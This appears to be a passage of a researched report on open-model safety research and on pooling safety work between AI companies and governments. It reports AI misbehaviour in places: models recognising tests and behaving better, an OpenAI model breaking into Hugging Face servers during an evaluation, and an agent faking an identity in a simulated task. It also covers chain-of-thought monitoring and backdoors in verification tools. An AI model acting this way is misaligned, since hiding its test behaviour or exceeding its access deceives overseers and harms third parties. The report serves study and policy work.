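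BLOOM's developers reported that the full model roughly matched the original GPT-3 in a broad comparison of English tasks and trailed newer models trained mainly on English. Biderman and colleagues on the Pythia team examined whether training on many languages had made BLOOM worse at English. They found that BLOOM did worse than other models on three English tests but not on another five, and concluded that any penalty was small and inconsistent. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, though, so the comparison is more informative about BLOOM's smaller versions than about the full model.

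Researchers also used BLOOM to study how models learn. BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J were among the few large models with public training data, so researchers could test whether a model answers questions better when the relevant facts appear more often in its data. But BLOOM had too few checkpoints to show how this effect develops during training. Researchers also couldn't compare BLOOM with another model trained on BigScience's ROOTS dataset, because according to Biderman and colleagues, none existed as of April 2023.

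BLOOM was about fifteen times as large as the biggest Pythia model and took far more people to build, yet Pythia was better suited to controlled experiments. A project meant mainly to help safety researchers would do better to train several smaller models and save many checkpoints.

### EvalEval and Inspect

Some of the same people now work together on evaluation without training a model. EvalEval, short for "evaluating evaluations", is a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. In February 2026 the coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public collection for test results, which are otherwise scattered across papers, leaderboards and blog posts. The coalition's Evaluation Cards help people find and interpret these results.

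The coalition has also studied what developers disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The team checked each report and source for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

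Developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was getting worse. Outsiders tested for bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. But more independent testing would fill only some of the gaps, because outsiders can't discover where a company got its data or how much it paid its moderators. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped a product win customers or a rule required them.

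Reuel and colleagues disclose that some coalition members had helped build models or write evaluations in the sample. They applied the same procedure to everything in the sample, which reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it. They also left out joint testing by developers and bodies such as AISI, because it covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study covers safety broadly and can't show whether companies neglect tests for deception or loss of control.

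AISI maintains its own open-source tool for safety evaluations, Inspect. Like the Harness, Inspect separates the parts of a test so that people can reuse them. These parts are a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. People can therefore test whether a model can complete a long task with tools, as well as whether it picks the right answer to a question.

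Inspect shows another way to maintain what the volunteer projects pioneered, though it didn't come out of them. Linåker and colleagues recommend it as an example for governments that want to support open safety tools. A public institute can pay people to fix bugs and answer questions, which volunteers often get tired of doing. But a change of government policy could end the funding or alter the priorities. Since the code is open, other people could continue the work if they had the staff.

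### Do the results hold for frontier models?

Much alignment research now uses open models, even at companies that have stronger models of their own. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) mentions that all projects in the company's fellowship programme use open-weight models. This research is much more valuable if its results also apply to the frontier models that cause the most concern.

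Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For two of the ten, the agents worked on the fully open Olmo-3-7B.

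The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the test scores and tried again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on those tests. The researchers then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and used a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held for all ten behaviours. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, so the methods didn't depend entirely on the quirks of one developer's models.

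However, the largest model in that comparison had only 14 billion parameters, and BLOOM was already more than twelve times as large in 2022. Success at 3 billion and 14 billion parameters is meaningful evidence for a method, but the method could still fail on a frontier model that has had far more training and can recognise when it is being tested.

An earlier experiment did go all the way to a commercial model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success as follows:

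gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best achievable score − weak model's score)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods for a pair of small Qwen models and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

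The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from random variation. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues give it a score of 0.78 on the small models, well below the record of 0.97. The highest-scoring method may therefore never have been tested on the larger model.

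One failed attempt with one method doesn't prove that such findings can't transfer. Wen and colleagues suspect that their technique for getting Sonnet 4's own judgements, which the method relies on, was too simple. But the agents' ideas also transferred unevenly between subjects, even with the same small models. The record-setting method, which the agents had developed on chat data, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. A developer therefore shouldn't expect such a method to keep working without more work when the subject, model and training system all change.

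Chen and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 searched for that data by experimenting on Opus 4.8 itself, so the result suggests that the search procedure works on large models. It is not evidence that a fix discovered on a small open model would work on a large one.

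Findings about how models behave may transfer less well than training methods. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that notices a safety test might behave better than usual, which would make the test misleading. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness increased predictably with size. If this held generally, researchers could estimate a frontier model's awareness from much smaller models.

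*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the rule on 11 models from three families and found that it didn't hold. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the internal signal didn't consistently strengthen with model size and sometimes weakened. The signal also peaked in earlier layers as the models grew. The 2025 study had excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, which now seems like a sign that the rule depended on the choice of models.

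If results vary this much between families, outsiders would learn more about a frontier model from a small model in the same family than from an unrelated open one. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release such small models. It cites experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. Researchers found vectors on models with up to a billion parameters and translated them to much larger ones, where they usually performed within 5 to 10% of vectors made directly for the larger model.

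The proposal would probably help, but it is a policy argument, and its evidence comes from interventions that researchers could check on the larger model. Outsiders with only the small relative couldn't make that check. Pythia's models were trained on the same data in the same order, which made them about as closely related as models of different sizes can be, but the smallest still missed four-fifths of what the largest had memorised.

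## Pooling safety work between companies

Frontier developers can check on their own models whether a result from a small open model holds, and they would learn more by comparing notes. Pooling means sharing safety staff, money, computing, model access or findings between organisations that otherwise work separately. The risk to a company depends largely on what it has to share:

| Form of pooling | What each company shares | What a rival could gain |
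|---|---|---|
| Published methods and joint papers | Finished results and some researchers' time | Little that other readers don't get |
| Tests of each other's models | Access to a model, perhaps with some safeguards off | Knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
| Incident reports | Details of failures and attacks | Embarrassing facts, and clues about unreleased models |
| Common standards | Some control over testing and release | Influence over when the company can launch a product |
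| Joint staff or computing | People, processors and probably unreleased models | Training methods and plans |

This order is only approximate, since a detailed incident report can reveal more than a routine test.

### Published methods and joint papers

A company can publish a safety method without an agreement, and its rivals can use it the same day. Joint papers need a little more trust, because researchers with different employers have to discuss unfinished work. On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and two safety research organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. They propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many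 settings, such as seeking reward.

Theory and position papers suit rival companies because their researchers can work on them together without seeing each other's models. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper argues that developers should try to preserve their ability to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

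A paper with authors from several companies is weak evidence that the companies pooled anything. It shows that the companies let their staff take part, but not that anyone shared a finding their company would otherwise have kept secret.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to the reports they published that August, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other API access to its models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither had to share weights or training data.

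Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 were sometimes too eager to agree with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. On a test of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

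These findings are useful partly because a competitor has little reason to design tests that make the other company's model look good. But all the models were already public, so the tests came too late to affect their release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the omission just as well.

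The same access can help a competitor build a better product. Around that time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of use, which forbid using Claude to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Rivals can therefore continue a narrow safety arrangement during a commercial dispute, at least when the arrangement covers only public models.

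Testing in pairs doesn't scale well. Two companies need only two sets of tests, but six companies that each tested the other five would need 30. A shared tester would need to run only six, although every company would have to trust it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing body for pooling safety work between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to a copy of the Forum's tax return on Siviq, each voting member appoints one director, so no single company formally controls the board. Most of the directors named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or public affairs rather than safety research.

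Much of the Forum's output is published advice on how to test models, set risk thresholds and protect systems from theft. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. The *Deep Ignorance* team decided what to release in a similar way, but here competitors had to agree on the categories.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information of three kinds:

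- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the information sharing as voluntary and reports that the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope. By comparison, BigScience planned, trained and finished a whole model in about a year and a half, although its volunteers weren't giving competitors details of their own weaknesses.

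The Frontier Model Forum's later *Progress Update* says that members have shared security flaws, collections of successful attacks and improved safety procedures. Outsiders have to take the Forum's word for much of this. A commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

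The Forum has little money for an organisation with such rich members. It received $2 million in the year to June 2024 and $3 million the year after, about as much as EleutherAI's annual budget. These sums are consistent with a fee of $500,000 per company, paid first by the four founders and then by all six members. In the first year the Forum spent only $1.03 million, about a fifth of it ($202,278) on legal fees. It spent 55% of its outlay on programmes in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest on administration.

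Members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors paid for the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million scheme that supports outside researchers. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether models can help people solve practical problems in virology. Another funded about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were being held back until a review determined whether they were too dangerous to publish.

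The companies pooled money without having to reveal secrets to each other. But the two rounds total just over $9 million across two years, which would fund little frontier research.

The Forum also doesn't include many of the companies that an incident could affect. During a safety evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, BigScience's former host. Hugging Face isn't a member, and neither is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A useful incident system would have to include the victims of a failure as well as the companies whose models caused it. In May 2026, more than a year after its members signed their agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

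### A standards body without the government

Adopting common standards requires more of a company than sharing facts does, because the company may have to change what it does. A statement of principles is the easiest kind of standard to agree on. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for responsible AI in December 2026, after two months of negotiations. Like BigScience's charter, such principles may help later discussions, but they can't do much on their own if a signatory ignores them.

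Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body to write detailed standards. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, September 2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that they intended to set it up without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working together. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

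The new authority would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account by 李, adds that the authority would work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

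Its governance was just as unsettled. The group was considering people for senior posts including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was a possible scientific adviser. The group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list.

FINRA is a misleading model in one respect, because the law backs its power over members. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. The companies had first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but the White House dropped a draft order after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, by 李's account. Without a law behind it, the authority could probably punish a member only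 as far as the member had agreed in advance, and a company that disliked the rules could leave.

The companies also hadn't settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation at first, but they could if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority would make it harder for such developers to compete, since the three founders would be writing rules for others. An independent chair, published votes and funding from outside the three companies would help. The National Library of Norway's joint projects had outside funding of this kind.

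### Joint staff, computing and pauses

Sharing staff or computing is the most demanding form of pooling, and the AI Safety Fund is the closest the Forum's members have come to it. Felstead lists shared computing as one way companies could cooperate, because it would allow thorough testing even when a company's own safety team can't get enough processors. But a joint team would need access to the models it was working on, and its members could take what they learned back to their employers.

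OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that the charter has no measurable test for when this commitment would apply. A competitor would also have to accept the help, and the two companies would need an agreement that antitrust law might forbid.

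Companies could also agree to pause development when a model shows a dangerous ability. They wouldn't necessarily have to share staff or weights, but each would need to believe that the others had stopped. They would therefore have to let someone check what their computers are running, which is probably harder to accept than writing a joint paper or exchanging tests.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

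American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint safety test would probably fall under the rule of reason, but a joint pause could look like competitors agreeing to limit what they sell.

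Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver. He compared them to airlines, which compete for passengers but cooperate on safety.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues instead that fear of antitrust law is "a central factor" keeping developers from working together. A company's lawyers may not let a researcher call a competitor about an urgent flaw, even if a court would eventually approve. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and getting an answer from it about a specific plan can take months. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't stop customers from suing.

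The best evidence for this view comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, who testified to Congress about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Meserole said antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Distillation threatens all the members' profits, so a lack of interest can't easily explain their reluctance.

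The essay discloses that its writers helped develop the legislation it recommends, so it isn't neutral. It also admits that rivalry may limit cooperation. A company that doesn't want to share can use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a lawyer's warning is the real reason.

The bill they support, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information or help one another with serious AI security risks, including loss of control over AI. It would also cover coordinated delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Claims Journal reported in September that the bill had become part of an annual defence bill, but that any such proposal had little chance of passing in 2026.

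Most antitrust experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary or unwise, though many wanted guidance from regulators. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one unnamed expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had argued competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

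The survey asked about agreements to slow down or coordinate new releases, which are harder to defend than joint tests. An expert who opposes an exemption may still doubt that such an agreement would be legal. The difficulty of defending these agreements may also explain why AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports, even though OpenAI sees no need for an exemption covering safety work in general. The administration suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors.

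The legal danger is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly welcomed it. By 21 September the three companies and Google were facing a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit may fail, but it supports Just Security's point that approval from regulators wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits by their own customers.

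Lehane's position is persuasive for published methods, joint papers and tests of public models, which companies already share without an exemption, but much less so for pauses. Incident reports fall in between, because a warning about a flaw does little harm to competition, but one that reveals a rival's launch date could do more. Regulators could help most here by publishing examples of what companies may tell each other.

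### The OpenAI dismissals

A company's confidentiality rules may forbid sharing that the law allows. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, one of the broadest collaborations between people at rival companies.

The Associated Press set out the two sides' differing accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and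 replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason to control what left the company, since an outside evaluator can learn about unreleased models and security flaws. But a company might also enforce its rules more strictly when a disclosure is embarrassing. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the researchers told METR and what their instructions were.

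Either way, an employee at a frontier developer now has reason to be more careful about talking to an evaluator. METR is not a competitor, and helping it is supposed to be a normal part of safety work. If people can lose their jobs in a dispute over that relationship, they will probably be even more reluctant to call someone at Google or Anthropic about a worrying result. Companies that want to pool safety work need to tell their staff in writing what they may share and with whom, and to have someone outside the chain of command who can settle unclear cases quickly.

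### How far the open projects are a guide

EleutherAI avoided much of this problem by working in public, so nobody needed permission to discuss a failed experiment. Frontier developers could also work in public on test software and general methods, and reserve legal review for material that has to stay secret.

The open projects are also a good guide to choosing tasks. The 2025 exchange of tests and the AI Safety Fund's grants are both modular, like work on the LM Evaluation Harness. A joint training run would be much harder, as BigScience found, and companies don't need one to learn about each other's safety problems.

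Having a legal entity solves some problems that BigScience had without one. The Forum can sign agreements, employ people and make grants, and its equal seats prevent any company from controlling it the way Hugging Face controlled BigScience. But equal seats can also make it hard to act, because no company has the authority Hugging Face had to finish the work when others are late. If Google assigned its own engineers to rescue a joint safety project, OpenAI and Anthropic would want to know what those engineers could see.

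BigScience's members all wanted the same model to exist and benefited when it came out, and they were not selling rival frontier models. Their difficulties came mostly from coordinating so many people. Six companies with paid staff can coordinate far more easily, but they have more reason to withhold information from each other.

If a company discovered that a common training technique teaches its unreleased model to hide mistakes, warning other companies could prevent the same failure elsewhere. But the warning would also reveal that the company uses the technique, that its next model has a problem, and perhaps that its launch will be late. A BigScience volunteer who found such a flaw could have posted it in the project's chat the same day, while the company's researcher would need permission from a manager and a lawyer, who would both have good reasons to refuse.

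## Pooling safety work between countries

Governments could organise safety work that companies won't do by themselves. They can fund it, sign treaties and order companies to cooperate, but they also have military secrets and rivals of their own. Proposals range from shared testing methods to a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

### The main proposals

Several proposals for quite different institutions share the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits an early version to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. Marcus wanted a very large collaboration on basic research, with scientists from many fields and results shared globally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists other possible aims, such as lending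 processors to any large research project or working only on public goods like clean energy. It does not settle who would get to use the resulting models.

A later version of the idea is meant partly to help Europe catch up. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then published *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a detailed blueprint for an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and stimulate European industry. Pataki and Reddel put the cost at €30–35 billion. An institution meant to stimulate European industry would compete with American and Chinese developers, giving them less reason to share safety findings with it.

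*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible AI Safety Project that would do only safety research. It would have its own processors and engineers and recruit leading experts, but it would study models that companies had already built, under agreements with them. Governments could sponsor it, though it could also draw on companies and civil society.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of computing. Powerful states such as the United States and China could start it, and all other countries could join. Members would order cloud companies to block training runs above that limit, check each other's enforcement, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023)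 proposes the same institution alongside a global cap on computing.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to make them provably safe. It would build stronger ones only if it succeeded. All members would share benefits such as medical breakthroughs, but only a small, vetted staff would see the most sensitive research. They would work on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

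The most modest option is for countries to keep their own laboratories and develop ways to check one another's claims, for example about how much computing power a training run used.

| Proposal | Who would join | What they would share | Who would hold the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's CERN for AI | Countries around the world | Funding and research results | Left open |
| European CERN for AI | Mainly European countries | Money, researchers and computing | Presumably the new institution |
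| AI Safety Project | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Experts, computing and safety findings | The companies that built them |
| MAGIC | Any country that accepts the ban | Enforcement, funding and benefits | MAGIC alone |
| Joint verification research | Potentially rivals such as the US and China | Methods for checking claims | Each country's own developers |

Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would ever accept MAGIC or how its members would vote. The voting rules matter a lot, because whoever controlled MAGIC would control all the most advanced AI.

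### What CERN offers as a model

CERN was founded in 1954 with the backing of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, and is now funded by more than twenty member states. Under the CERN Convention, they pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but admitting a new member requires every existing member to agree. The Convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

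Equal votes protect small countries, but the United States and China would probably not let a majority of smaller members decide what happens to a model with military uses. The publication rule would be even harder to copy, because MAGIC would have to keep many of its results secret. A method that makes a small, safe model more capable might do the same for a large, unsafe one.

Particle physics also differs from AI in its economics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that projects like CERN have high fixed costs that universities and even some countries cannot afford. Physicists share one accelerator because they have no realistic alternative, and no company is racing to build a better one. AI companies can buy processors and train competing models, so a slow international laboratory could fall behind. Something similar may already be happening in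 nuclear fusion, where the multinational ITER reactor is nine years behind schedule and private start-ups are on course to overtake it.

Chatham House adds that CERN has historically focused on fundamental science rather than technical standards. It is therefore a better template for a research centre than for an institution that decides which AI systems companies may release. The AI Safety Project is probably the closest match to CERN, since it would mostly need expensive equipment and good researchers. Unlike CERN, however, it would need companies to give it access to what it studies, since developers control their models.

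### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge possible joint work by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a participant the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

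They apply these criteria to four areas of research and find the first two in the table easier to share than the others:

| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a rival hides a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit themselves |
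| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable AI, or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can hack | Partners learn how to get more out of a model, or learn about cyber secrets |

Cold War rivals managed similar risks. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from avoiding accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI inspection could similarly confirm the size of a training run without revealing the training method.

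Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of each area but not the benefits, so the safest areas aren't necessarily the most useful. Protocols are fairly safe to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, which also limits what anyone can learn from them. Verification is technically harder but could be much more valuable, since any treaty limiting AI would depend on it.

One proposal for guarding against hidden backdoors is to develop verification tools as open-source software and pay people who find flaws. Open model projects have relevant experience, since EleutherAI maintains testing software that rival developers use and anyone can inspect. A verification tool would need the same kind of trust from countries that distrust each other.

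### The network of testing institutes

Governments have made some progress on evaluations, though mainly with their allies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

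The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Member countries still have their own priorities. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

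Members have run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, tried one model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together, according to Singapore AISI. The second covered ten languages and required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though generally within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The United States isn't listed as a participant in the second or third test.

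The third test examined AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. One half, led by Singapore, dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how it worked:

1. Staff took tasks from public test sets and turned questions into jobs, so that "write instructions to do x" became "do x". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
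2. They adapted or wrote simulated tools, such as a fake code-search service, so that the agents couldn't harm anyone.
3. The institutes translated the 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
4. Singapore ran every version on two models, one closed and one open-weight.
5. People at the institutes read what the agents had done in their languages and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other AI models marked the same attempts separately.

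In one type of task, an agent has to post some messages from a file, but one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do, and fails if it posts the password or refuses the whole job. Refusing counts as a failure because an assistant that won't do harmless work isn't much use.

The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The open-weight model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The AI judges' results differed from the human markers' on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because the judges were more lenient. In one case a judge correctly identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

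These scores partly reflect things other than safety. On some tasks an agent failed if it couldn't work the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong during execution. Translation could also make an agent look worse in a particular language, because a tool could break if someone translated a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up. Each model attempted each task only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

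Seah and colleagues focused more on improving the tests than on ranking the models. They concluded that institutes should agree beforehand on how to judge unclear cases, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal details to a doctor. They also recommended making the tools realistic, because some agents detected that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for a government application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

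Britain led the other half of the test, which covered hacking. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models, and several members shared the reading of the results. Technical faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one had faults in its test environment.

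The work could be divided into separate parts, like work on EleutherAI's Harness, and each country contributed speakers of languages that the others lacked. Singapore did much of the central work, but Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its marking of the English results. No country had to share secrets, because most of the tasks were public and the subject was fraud rather than biological weapons.

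In July 2026, about twenty months after its first joint test, the Network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. The guidance is meant for independent testers and should make their results easier to compare, but it doesn't give them access to any company's models.

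### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM's members go beyond testing and are building models together. The consortium began work in early 2025 and aims to produce fully open models for all the official EU languages. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists 20 partners, including universities, companies and public supercomputing centres. The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, on its page *OpenEuroLLM*, lists 19 in nine countries and puts the EU's contribution at €20.65 million. National agencies are among the funders covering the rest.

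Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a company in Finland, co-leads it. As in OpenGPT-X, the partners divide the work into packages, such as evaluation, which the ELLIS Institute Tübingen leads. A board that includes open-source developers and legal experts has a purely advisory role on strategy, according to *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025).

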